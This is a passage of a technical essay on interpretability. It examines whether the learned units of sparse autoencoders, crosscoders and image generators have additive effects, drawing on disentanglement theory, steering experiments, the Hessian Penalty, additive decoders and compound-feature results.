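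Variables can also be dependent without interacting. If the second coin always copies the first, their total correlation is one bit, the most that two fair coins can have. But if the output is y = a + b, their effects still add exactly, which an experimenter could confirm by setting each coin separately. Independence concerns only which combinations of values occur in the data, so it doesn't determine whether the coins interact, which depends on what the network does with each combination.

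Independence does prevent a different problem, in which a regression on one unit picks up the effect of another. This happened in Guo and colleagues' example because the two coordinates always matched. If a unit is independent of everything else that affects the output, the regression slope equals the unit's average effect. For the coins, the average effect of a is 0.5 on the product and 0 on the exclusive-or. Both averages are correct, but the effect on a single toss never equals the average.

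### What the data cannot decide

Independence is not even enough to find the right units. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for data generated from two or more independent continuous factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. There are always infinitely many ways to transform such factors into new variables that have the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on all of the old factors. Both sets of variables can generate the same data, so a method that has only the data has no basis for preferring the original factors.

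The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first reverses the rotation can produce the same images from them.

Whether the units interact can differ between the two descriptions. If a network computes y = z₁z₂, then z₁ and z₂ have no effect except through their interaction. In the new variables, the same output is

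y = (u₁² − u₂²)/2

which is a sum of one curve for each unit, with no interaction. For y = z₁² − z₂² it is the other way round, since that equals 2u₁u₂. The total correlation is zero in both descriptions, so penalising it cannot favour the additive one.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says the theorem holds even with unlimited data. To recover the true factors, a method needs labels of some kind, or assumptions that suit the data. But the theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. The theorem also covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result should hold for dependent ones.

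The theorem has only limited consequences for SAEs, because rotation changes their loss. Activation values of (1, 0) have a total size of 1, but a rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71), with a total of 1.41. Sparsity is therefore the kind of assumption the theorem requires, and it leads to the right units only if the properties in the network are sparse. Researchers who study a finished network can also intervene on it, which the theorem doesn't consider. In the rotation example, interventions would show that z₁ and z₂ interact and that u₁ and u₂ do not, but they would not show which pair generated the data.

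Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The penalties made the units less correlated when their values were sampled from the encoder's distribution. But people normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for most methods the total correlation of the means rose as the penalty became stronger. The exception was a method that penalises correlations between the means directly. So these objectives often fail to produce independence, let alone additivity, in the units people use.

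### Scores that compare units with known concepts

When researchers know which concepts vary in their data, they can score how well the units match them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) takes the unit whose activation correlates most strongly with each concept and averages these correlations. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe a more detailed set of scores. They train a probe, a separate small model, to predict the concepts from the units, and record how important each unit is for each prediction. The name stands for five scores:

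- Disentanglement is high if each unit matters for only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one unit.
- Informativeness is high if the predictions are accurate.
- Explicitness is high if a simple probe predicts as well as a complex one.
- Size is the number of concepts divided by the number of units.

A unit's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the concepts. With four concepts, a unit scores 1 if it is important for only one, 0.77 if its importance is split 90% to 10% between two, and 0 if it is equally important for all four. Disentanglement can be 0 even when informativeness and explicitness are perfect. For example, if every unit is an equal mixture of all the concepts, a linear probe can still separate the concepts perfectly.

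Eastwood and colleagues prove that the units match the concepts one to one, apart from their order and sign, if the first four scores are all 1, there are as many units as concepts, and the measure of importance meets certain conditions.

Even perfect scores would not rule out interactions. If the two coins are both the units and the concepts, all five scores are 1 whether the output is a + b or the exclusive-or, because the probe predicts the concepts from the units and the calculation doesn't use the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues write that perfect scores would let one predict the result of steering several units by linear extrapolation, but the coin example shows that this also requires the later layers to respond linearly.

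The scores can also overstate how well units match concepts. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested them on artificial units built with a known relation to the concepts. The MCC of thoroughly mixed units approached 1 when the concepts were strongly correlated. In one test with half as many units as samples, random units scored 0.83. The disentanglement score of linearly mixed units rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per concept to about 0.80 with 10. SAEs have far more than 10 units for every concept a researcher is likely to label.

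### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues compared scores of this kind with steering experiments on the same units. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with known values of four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence about science. The training set contained about 382,000 sentences, and the test set about 1,000.

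They could also make concepts correlate during training by including more sentences that were both positive and about science. The correlation between these two values ranged from 0 to 1. They trained only the SAEs on the sentences and kept the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed. Most of the SAEs worked on a middle layer, but one type, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), worked on the final layer. The SSAE learns from the differences between the activation vectors of two sentences.

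All the SAEs had MCCs well below 1. Supervised probes trained on the labels did better until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, TopK and SSAE did best. SAEs that other groups had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best of the new ones.

This test avoided two of the problems that Joshi and colleagues describe. Mueller and colleagues chose the best unit for each concept on the training sentences and measured its correlation with that concept on the test sentences, so a chance match in the training sentences would not have raised the score. The concepts were also uncorrelated in the test set.

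The DCI-ES scores show why the correlations were low. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Most units carried information about a single concept, but each concept was spread over several units. When probes were limited to a certain number of units, they usually needed about 10 before their performance levelled off. The large number of units may partly explain the high disentanglement scores, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the models' neurons also far outnumber the concepts and scored lower.

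### Selectivity, independence and disjointness

Based on these scores, the researchers expected that steering a unit would affect only its own concept. For each concept value, they set the most strongly correlated unit to five times its maximum activation. They then used a linear probe on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

They judged the results by three criteria. Suppose a is the best unit for positive sentiment and b the best unit for past tense, and steering them has these effects on the log-odds:

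| Intervention | Change in positive sentiment | Change in past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a | 3 | 2 |
| Steer b | 0.5 | 3 |
| Steer both | 3.5 | 5 |

A unit's selectivity is the ratio of its effect on its own concept to its total effect on the other concepts, which is 3/2 = 1.5 for a and 3/0.5 = 6 for b. A concept's independence is the ratio of its own unit's effect on it to the total effect of the other concepts' units on it, which is 6 for positive sentiment and 1.5 for past tense. Disjointness is another name for additivity. Units a and b are disjoint because their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 on sentiment and 2 + 3 = 5 on tense, even though a has a large side effect on tense.

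The real units were much less selective than a and b. The table gives the average scores for a weak and a strong correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data.

| SAE and correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
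| TopK, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. Some units and concepts scored higher, up to 1.29 for selectivity and 1.67 for independence. A stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower the scores, and for the TopK SAE on Gemma both rose.

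Adding up the side effects makes them look somewhat larger than they are individually. The three concepts other than sentiment have eight values in total. If a unit for positive sentiment has a selectivity of 0.5, those eight values together move twice as much as positive sentiment does, but each moves only a quarter as much on average.

Some of the side effects may also come from the strength of the steering. All the scores in the table come from steering at five times the maximum, which is far outside the range in which the later layers normally operate. The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences and performed at chance on concepts they were not trained for, but they may not be accurate on such unusual activation vectors. Selectivity scores at one or two times the maximum would help to show whether the strength is responsible.

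The choice of units does not seem to explain this. Arad and colleagues found that the units that detect a concept are often not the ones that control it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with units chosen for their estimated influence on the probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

To test disjointness, they steered pairs of units from different concepts, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. For two targets, the log-odds of science and of positive sentiment, they compared the effect of steering both units together with the sum of the effects of steering each in a separate run. The R², the share of variation in the joint effects that the sums explained, was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 24 combinations of SAE, correlation, model and target, and rounded to 1.00 in 20 of them.

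### Additive side effects

These results show that additive units can still have unwanted effects. In the example, steering sentiment with unit a also shifts the tense by 2. This shift is perfectly predictable and involves no interaction, so removing every interaction from the network would leave it in place. Avoiding it would require a different unit or a second intervention that cancels it.

The reverse is possible too. Let a be a unit for praise and b a unit for emphasis, with

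sentiment = 3a + 2ab

If both units start at 0, steering b alone has no effect on sentiment, so b looks harmless in a test of single units. But steering both units together raises sentiment by 5, while their separate effects add up to 3. A selectivity test from one starting point can therefore miss an interaction.

Mueller and colleagues conclude from the additive effects that the units operate in separate subspaces. This doesn't follow, because even units with parallel decoder directions can have additive effects. Their main conclusion, that a lack of interaction between two units does not make either selective, is sound and doesn't depend on that inference.

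The correlational scores did not predict the lack of selectivity. It is unclear whether they predict additivity, since all the SAEs in the steering tests had high disentanglement scores and nearly additive effects. Steering individual neurons, which had lower disentanglement scores, would have provided a comparison. If their effects were equally additive, the additivity would have little to do with disentanglement.

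### How much room does an R² of 0.98 leave?

An R² of 0.98 to 1.00 leaves at most 2% of the variation unexplained, whereas Ma and colleagues' additive model left 64% unexplained when they steered with combinations of 16 directions. The number of possible interactions could explain part of this gap, since two units form only one pair, while 16 directions form 120 pairs and many larger groups. Ma and colleagues also measured accuracy, which is a stricter test of additivity than the log-odds of a linear probe.

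The linear probe also makes additivity more likely. Its log-odds are an affine function of the final layer's activation vector, so any interaction has to arise between the steered layer and the final one. The SSAEs' units and the probe both use the final layer, so there may be no computation in between. If the steered vector is also the probe's input, the effects add by construction, and R² would be 1.00 for any pair of directions in any network. All eight R² values for the SSAEs are 1.00.

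For the ReLU and TopK SAEs, several layers lie between the unit and the probe. But the residual stream also carries the steered direction straight to the final layer, and at high strengths this direct contribution may outweigh the intermediate layers' response. The four values below 1.00 all come from these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, which has many more layers after the steered one than Pythia-70M does.

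A high R², like a low SAR₁, can hide interactions that are small compared with the main effects. Suppose a concept's own unit raises its log-odds by 4, an unrelated unit raises them by 0.4, and both together raise them by 4.2. The first unit halves the second unit's effect, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the sum of the separate effects, 4.4, misses the joint effect by only 0.2. If every prediction misses by 0.2 and the joint effects have a standard deviation of 2, then R² = 1 − 0.2²/2² = 0.99. Dividing each error by the smaller of the two separate effects would reveal such cases.

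The tested pairs were also unlikely to interact much. Each pair combined units for two different concepts, and low completeness means every concept had several other units that were never steered together. Units that share a concept are more likely to be redundant. In Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer, for example, the joint effects of units for the same biological process were much smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

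The four concepts are easy to combine, because the grammar varies them separately and none of them changes what another means. A past-tense sentence can be just as positive as a present-tense one. Negation would be a harder test. It makes "good" negative but "bad" mildly positive, so its effect on sentiment resembles the exclusive-or of the two coins. A model that handles such phrases correctly has to combine negation and sentiment non-additively, and steering a negation unit together with a praise unit would show whether the interaction appears between those two units.

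## Can training remove interactions directly?

One way to remove the interaction in y = 2a + b + 3ab is to train the network itself with a penalty on interactions, which changes the function it computes. A strong enough penalty would turn the function into a plain sum. The closest sum is wrong by 0.75 in all four on/off states of a and b, so a network whose task requires the original function would perform worse.

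They could also keep the network and change the units. Let u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, which is a rotation by 45 degrees. The same function is then

y = (3u + v)/√2 + 1.5u² − 1.5v²

The new units don't interact, and every output is the same as before. But anyone who switches a and b on and off will still measure an interaction of 3. A post-hoc dictionary such as an SAE can only make this second kind of change, because researchers fit it to a network with fixed weights.

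### Second derivatives as a measure of interaction

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) proposes a penalty of the first kind for generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers z into an image. The units are the entries of z. The penalty is meant to make the effect of changing one unit on the image independent of the other units.

The penalty uses second derivatives. In the toy network, the slope of y with respect to a is 2 + 3b, so it increases by 3 when b increases by 1. This rate, ∂²y/∂a∂b, is a mixed second derivative. An output's Hessian, H, is the table of all its second derivatives. The diagonal entries describe how the output curves in response to a single unit, and the off-diagonal entries describe interactions. For y = a² + b, the diagonal entry for a is 2 and the off-diagonal entries are 0. The Hessian Penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, so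 it doesn't discourage a unit from having a curved effect of its own.

Adding up the mixed derivative over a rectangle gives the four-term difference between its corners:

g(a, b) − g(a, b₀) − g(a₀, b) + g(a₀, b₀) = ∫∫ (∂²g/∂a∂b) da db

In the toy network, the derivative is 3 and the rectangle has an area of 1, so the interaction is 3. A box is a region that contains every combination of values within the units' ranges. If the off-diagonal entries are zero everywhere in a box, every four-term difference in the box is zero, so the function is additive there.

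A zero mixed derivative throughout a region rules out an interaction between a and b only if the region is a box or something similar. Suppose a is always close to 0 or close to 1, and the output equals 0 when a is close to 0 and equals b when a is close to 1. The mixed derivative is zero at every point that occurs, but the effect of b depends entirely on a.

Computing a full Hessian for every pixel would be too slow during training, so Peebles and colleagues estimate the penalty from random lists v of +1s and −1s. The quantity vᵀHv multiplies each entry Hᵢⱼ by vᵢvⱼ and adds up the results. A diagonal entry is always multiplied by 1 and contributes the same amount for every v, while the off-diagonal entries change sign at random. The variance over v therefore comes only from interactions:

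Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σ Hᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j

In the toy network, vᵀHv is either 6 or −6, with a variance of 36. The formula also gives 2 × (3² + 3²) = 36, where 3² appears twice because the Hessian contains each pair twice.

The generator G can supply vᵀHv without any derivatives:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

Peebles and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and typically two random lists, which takes five runs of the generator regardless of the number of units. The estimate is right on average but noisy. For the toy network, two lists would give either 0 or 72.

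Finite steps also let the method detect interactions caused by a ReLU's threshold. Exact second derivatives would miss these because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its threshold. But a step only helps if it crosses the threshold. For example, the ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 that receives 0.8 from each of two units has an input of 0.6 when both units are at 1. Steps of 0.1 change that input by at most 0.16, so the estimated interaction there is zero, although switching the units on and off gives an interaction of 0.6. The penalty affects this neuron only if training samples points near the threshold.

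### What the penalty did to image generators

Peebles and colleagues applied the penalty to ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, the generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Most of their generators had 12 units. They penalised interactions in ten intermediate layers, using the output with the largest penalty in each layer. Fine-tuning a trained generator with the penalty often worked as well as training one from scratch.

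One data set mixed photographs and line drawings of shoes. Before fine-tuning, raising the value of the sixth unit turned only some drawings into photographs, and the value at which this happened depended on the other 11 units. After fine-tuning, the change consistently happened at 0, so a value of 1 on this unit meant "photograph" whatever the other units' values were, at least in the examples shown.

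The researchers also checked the Hessians of individual pixels. The table compares generators fine-tuned with the penalty to ones trained equally long without it. The ratio is the average size of the Hessian's diagonal entries divided by the average size of its off-diagonal entries. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) roughly measures image quality, and lower is better. All the data sets except the first consist of computer-generated images of simple objects.

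| Data | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with penalty | FID without penalty | FID with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and drawings | 1.6 | 4.5 | 10.8 | 17.3 |
| One object, four properties vary | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Two objects, ten properties vary | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| One object, one property varies | 1.5 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Four properties, only three units | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 26.8 |

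The penalty made interactions weaker relative to each unit's own curvature in four of the five cases, but it usually made image quality somewhat worse. The generators were still far from additive. A Hessian for 12 units has 12 diagonal entries and 132 off-diagonal ones. If the average diagonal entry is 4.5 times the average off-diagonal entry, the off-diagonal entries add up to more than twice as much as the diagonal ones.

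Full additivity would be impossible for most of these images if every property had its own unit. A pixel shows the object only if the object's horizontal and vertical positions are both right, so its brightness is roughly a product of two functions, one for each position. A generator with separate units for the two positions therefore needs interactions to draw the object correctly. This conflict between additivity and separate units may account for some of the loss in quality.

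The penalty also has solutions that don't help anyone understand the network. If the generator ignores a unit, all of that unit's second derivatives are zero. This seems to have happened in the experiments: with four varying properties, six of the 12 units had almost no effect on the image, and with one varying property, only a single unit remained active. Peebles and colleagues present this as an advantage, since nobody knows in advance how many units a data set needs. A less welcome solution is to shrink the numbers. If a layer's outputs become ten times smaller and the next layer multiplies them by ten, the penalty on that layer falls by a factor of 100 and the images stay the same. They avoided this by applying the penalty after normalisation layers. (SAR doesn't have this problem because it divides by the readout's variance.)

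Not every active unit controlled a single property. In the images with two objects, one unit changed the colour of both, although the colours vary independently in the data. A network's units can be additive even if each combines several properties, and combining properties in one unit can be an easy way to satisfy the penalty.

### Rotating the units of a finished generator

In another experiment, Peebles and colleagues froze the weights of BigGAN, a larger image generator, and used the same penalty to find perpendicular directions in the space of z that interacted as little as possible. This changed how z was described without changing the network. Moving z along some of these directions rotated, zoomed or recoloured pictures of golden retrievers and churches. The separation was imperfect, since extreme zooms sometimes changed the background too. BigGAN's original units were better than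 the new directions at controlling properties such as lighting.

Since a Hessian is symmetric, some rotation always makes the Hessian of a single output diagonal at a single point. But one rotation may not work for every output and every point. For example, rotating by 45 degrees makes the output ab additive but creates an interaction in a² − b². No rotation makes both outputs additive, so making all effects additive in a network with both would require changing the function or using a different kind of unit.

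*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) suggests that ordinary GANs might already be close to the favourable case. Wang and Ponce measured how fast the image changes in each direction of z and found that a few directions account for most of the change. These directions were similar throughout the space. When the main directions from one point were tested at another, their rates of change had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the second point's own main directions, in both BigGAN and ProGAN. Many other directions had almost no visible effect, so rotating z to match each unit to one of these directions would give an ordinary generator many inactive units, like one trained with the Hessian Penalty. Three of the directions that Peebles and colleagues had found in BigGAN also lay almost entirely (96% or more) within the ten directions that change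 the image fastest.

Wang and Ponce propose comparing penalised generators with rotated ordinary ones, but they did not run the comparison, and they expected the penalised ones to vary less from point to point. Their results also don't show that rotation removes interactions, because their Hessian is a different one. It contains the second derivatives of the squared distance between two images, which near a given image depend only on the first derivatives of the pixels. When it is diagonal, the units change the image in perpendicular ways, but their effects need not add. For example, suppose an "image" of two pixels is

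(r cos θ, r sin θ)

Changing r and changing θ always move the image in perpendicular directions, so Wang and Ponce's Hessian is diagonal. But the effect of θ on each pixel is proportional to r, so the units still interact. Testing Wang and Ponce's suggestion would require measuring the pixel Hessians after the rotation.

### Additive decoders

The Hessian Penalty came without a proof that additive units would be the right ones. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, supply one for a certain class of images. They assume that the units fall into blocks and that each image is a sum with one term per block:

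f(z) = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + …

With two balls, each block could hold the horizontal and vertical position of one ball. A ball's two coordinates can interact freely, which avoids the problem with positions described above, but the balls can't interact with each other.

Suppose the real images arise in this way, and a trained encoder and additive decoder with the right number and size of blocks reconstruct them perfectly. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that every learned block then corresponds to one true block, though the order of the blocks and the coordinates within each may differ. The proof doesn't require the factors to be independent. It avoids the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues by restricting the decoder instead of the data's distribution.

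Additivity alone isn't enough for this result. A linear decoder is additive in any coordinates, so it would allow any mixture of the true units. The true decoder must therefore be "sufficiently nonlinear", which means that the first and second derivatives of all its blocks are linearly independent. For example, suppose one pixel is z₁² and the units are rotated by 45 degrees to give u₁ and u₂. The pixel becomes (u₁² + 2u₁u₂ + u₂²)/2, which contains an interaction, so an additive decoder can't produce it from the rotated units. But if the only pixel were z₁² + z₂², it would become u₁² + u₂², and an additive decoder could produce it from either set of units. To rule out such cases, the condition requires enough different pixels, at least ten for two balls with two coordinates each.

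Both decoders must also be smooth and invertible. The factor values in the training data must form a connected region, because otherwise a learned block might stand for one ball in one part of the data and the other ball elsewhere. Each block's own decoder must give different outputs for different positions.

The proof implies that an additive decoder can also draw combinations absent from its training images. Lachapelle and colleagues trained decoders on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. The additive decoder could still draw both balls high, because it had learned each ball's contribution separately. On these unseen combinations, it averaged 89.5 on a score that is 100 when the learned units match the true heights perfectly, while an ordinary decoder averaged 73.7. Both decoders reconstructed the training images well, but the additive decoder scored 91.5 on those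 images and the ordinary one 70.6.

Overlapping balls had to be left out of the data with two coordinates per ball, because when one ball hides another, the colour of a pixel depends on both positions, which an additive decoder can't represent. Most models that separate the objects in an image handle overlap with masks that assign each pixel to an object, but these masks make the decoder non-additive. Both balls could be put in a single block, but then the theorem would no longer guarantee that the model separates them.

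### Allowing simple interactions

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) shows that units can be identifiable even if they interact. Its principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front half of a car can't move without the back half, but the whole car can move without the street. Some interaction between concepts still has to be possible, since a shop window may reflect a car.

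They define the complexity of an interaction by the derivatives that vanish. (Their "first-order interaction" is additivity, so the numbers are one higher than one might expect.)

| Interaction of at most order | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At any point, a and b affect different outputs | y₁ = a, y₂ = b |
| 1 | Mixed second derivatives are zero | y = a² + b |
| 2 | Mixed third derivatives are zero | y = 2a + b + 3ab |

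If different concepts interact at order n at most, then however a concept is split in two, its parts must interact at an order higher than n. If a concept has only one unit, the derivative of order n + 1 with respect to that unit must be nonzero everywhere.

Under this assumption, Brady and colleagues prove that a model recovers the true concepts if it is invertible, reproduces the data and has interactions of at most order n between its own groups of units. They prove this for n = 0, 1 and 2, and conjecture that it extends to higher orders. The n = 1 case includes the theorem on additive decoders. They also require the asymmetry to hold under any linear change of coordinates within a concept, and they make assumptions about the training data and the independence of derivatives similar to those of Lachapelle and colleagues.

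The toy network shows why the asymmetry matters. It has an interaction of order 2 between a and b, but its third derivative with respect to each is zero, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption for n = 2. The units a and b are indeed not identifiable from the formula, because the rotated units u and v also stay within the limit.

For n = 2, the generator is a sum of separate functions, one per concept, plus products of pairs of units with fixed coefficients. A unit's effect can then depend on other units, but only in a simple way, as in "a adds 2, and 3 more if b is on". Measurements over a small range of a and b are enough to determine the coefficient 3, which applies to all other values too. If the true generator and the model both have this form everywhere, a model that recovers the concepts on the training data also recovers them in combinations absent from that data.

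Penalising such high-order derivatives in a large model would take too much computation, so Brady and colleagues use attention weights instead. In their image model, each pixel can attend to several groups of units, called slots, which should each represent one object. The penalty adds up the products of the pixel's attention weights for every pair of slots. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a product of 0.25, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and the penalty is zero if the pixel attends to just one slot. They combine it with the β-VAE's penalty on the amount of information in the units. The table shows how far each pixel depended on a single slot, as a percentage averaged over three runs.

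| Penalties | Simple shapes | Scenes with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention only | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Information only | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| Both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from limiting the information. The attention penalty adds two to four points, but without the information penalty it didn't help at all on the scenes with reflections. A decoder that draws each object almost separately scored higher on those scenes (95.3), but it couldn't reproduce the reflections. So a stricter method removes some interactions that are needed to reproduce the images.

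The attention penalty is also stricter than the theorem requires. It applies whenever a pixel draws on two slots, even if their contributions simply add.

### From a proof about a model to a penalty on its dictionary

*Interactions between crosscoder features* applies a similar idea to the units of a language model that has already been trained. Its penalty comes from an attempt to prove that the model has a low loss. One could prove this by running the model on every text in the data set. A "compact proof" needs less computation because it uses some understanding of how the model works, in this case a crosscoder's units.

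The proof limits the difference between the model's activation vector and the crosscoder's reconstruction at each layer in turn:

error after the layer ≤ K × (error before it) + ‖f(x̂) − x̂′‖

Here f is the layer, K limits how much it can amplify a difference, and x̂ and x̂′ are the reconstructions before and after it. To bound the last term with little computation, the researchers replace f(x̂) with a sum of functions gᵢ(uᵢ), one for each unit i, where uᵢ is the unit's activation value. Each function depends only on uᵢ, not on the other units or the context. This is the assumption that an activation value has the same effect on every input. Any difference between f(x̂) and the sum is an error that the researchers have to account for in the proof.

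For an MLP, they choose a very simple sum. At each neuron and for each token, they keep only the dominant unit, the one with the largest contribution to the neuron's input, and ignore the others. Removing 0.4 from the input of a ReLU can't change its output by more than 0.4, so the sizes of the ignored contributions limit the error. The interaction metric for a dominant unit i and another unit j is the size of j's contribution, multiplied by the strength of the neuron's output weights and rescaled to make layers comparable. The metric doesn't depend on the size of i's contribution, as long as it is larger than j's.

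The paper acknowledges that the bounds are far too loose to prove anything about a whole model. But the metric is easy to compute, so the researchers turned it into a penalty. They added λ times the average size of all non-dominant contributions to the crosscoder's training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Training changes only the crosscoder's weights, not those of the story-writing language model, which has 33 million parameters.

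### What fewer contributions per neuron cost

The penalty raised the dominant unit's average share of the contributions to a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%.

Keeping only the dominant units' contributions in one layer retained 63% of the full crosscoder's performance at λ = 200, compared with 10% without the penalty. Automatically generated labels remained about as accurate as before, at least for the crosscoder with λ = 1,000.

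A strong penalty harms the crosscoder more than the reconstruction error indicates. At λ = 1,000, the error was only about 20% higher than without the penalty, but the full crosscoder retained half as much of the model's performance in the layer shown. It had apparently lost parts of the activation vectors that were small but important for predictions. Fidelity also varies by layer. With all units kept, it falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so a dominant unit that retains most of the crosscoder's performance in the last layer would explain little of what the model does there.

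The relation between concentration and reconstruction error was similar for models with 14 million to a billion parameters, but very different for a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Each neuron in this network combines at least a sine and a cosine, which carry separate information. In this network, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant unit's share went above 60%. The penalty couldn't change how the neurons worked, and the crosscoder could no longer describe them accurately.

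Even where the dominant units retain most of the performance, the effect of a unit's activation still depends on which other units are active, because the researchers choose the dominant unit separately for each neuron and token. A unit that contributes 0.5 to a neuron counts in full if every other contribution is smaller, but not at all if another unit contributes 0.8.

### Contributions that add still count as interactions

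The metric measures how much the smaller contributions could interact, not how much they do. Suppose two units contribute 0.8 and 0.5 to a ReLU neuron. For each of three biases, the table gives the neuron's output, the four-term interaction, and the metric (before scaling by the output weights).

| Bias | Neither unit | Only 0.8 | Only 0.5 | Both | Interaction | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
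| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a bias of 0, the neuron stays in its linear range and the effects add exactly. With a bias of −2, it is never active. The metric is 0.5 in both cases, the same as for the neuron where the units do interact.

A metric near zero rules out a strong interaction at a ReLU neuron, because the interaction between two units can never be larger than the smaller of their contributions. But the metric can also be high when the contributions are additive, so the penalty pushes the crosscoder to eliminate those contributions too. This may be one reason why a strong penalty damages the reconstruction so much, since removing them makes the sums less accurate without any gain in additivity.

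Removing units according to the paper's metric had similar effects to removing them according to the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, a more direct measure that averages four-term differences over different sets of active units. With the penalty, a larger part of each neuron's output came from single units and a smaller part from pairs, so the penalty reduced interactions among the crosscoder's units as well as overlap. The comparison covers only individual MLP neurons, not attention or normalisation, which can make units interact even if each neuron has only one contributor.

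## When interactions vanish from a description, where can they have gone?

Describing a trained network with new units doesn't change the network, so if the effects of the new units add up better than those of the old units, the interaction has moved to another part of the description. In the rotation example, it moved into each unit's own curve. It can also move into units that represent combinations, the part of the activation vector that the units leave out, or the scale of the readout.

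### One unit per combination

The toy network y = 2a + b + 3ab becomes additive if we introduce a compound unit c, which is on when a and b are both on:

y = 2a + b + 3c

The same trick works for any function of on-off units. We add a compound for every group of two or more units, which is on when all the group's members are on. We then assign the coefficients, starting with the smallest groups. The constant is the output with everything off. Each single unit gets what it adds by itself, and each compound gets whatever is still missing when only its members are on. In the toy network, the output is 6 when a and b are both on. Together they account for 3 of this, so c gets the other 3. The procedure always works because each step corrects the output for one state without changing it for the earlier ones. Since K units have 2^K possible states, it needs at most 2^K − 1 terms besides the constant.

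That is 3 terms for two units, 65,535 for 16, and about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units, which is roughly how many can be active on one token in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even a table of random outputs would be perfectly additive in such units, so additivity alone is no evidence that a description is good. The description is no simpler either, since the toy network needs the numbers 2, 1 and 3 with or without c. If the K units didn't interact, K coefficients would be enough.

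One could also give every combination a unit of its own. Let p be on when a occurs without b, q when b occurs without a, and r when both occur. Then

y = 2p + q + 6r

and at most one of the three units is active on any input. This suits a training penalty on activity. It also means that p, q and r never get a chance to interact on natural inputs. The table shows how much y falls when we remove a unit.

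| Properties in the input | Remove a | Remove p | Remove r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 2 | 2 | (inactive) |
| a and b | 5 | (inactive) | 6 |

The effect of a varies, while p always has an effect of 2 and r always has an effect of 6. But p has a less regular condition for being active: a was active whenever its property occurred, while p is active only when that property occurs without b. The interaction that made a's effect vary is now an exception in when p is active, and if a interacts with ten other properties, p needs ten exceptions. Someone who labels p from the texts that activate it most will probably call it "a", and will then be wrong about every text that contains both a and b.

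### Do sparse autoencoders learn compounds?

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this in a case where they knew the true features. Each input combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, like a colour and a shape, giving four features and four equally common pairs. A small network compressed each input to two numbers, and the researchers trained SAEs on those. The SAEs nearly always learned the pairs rather than the individual features. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found even a single true feature. Changing the learning rate and the strength of the penalty over a hundredfold range rarely helped.

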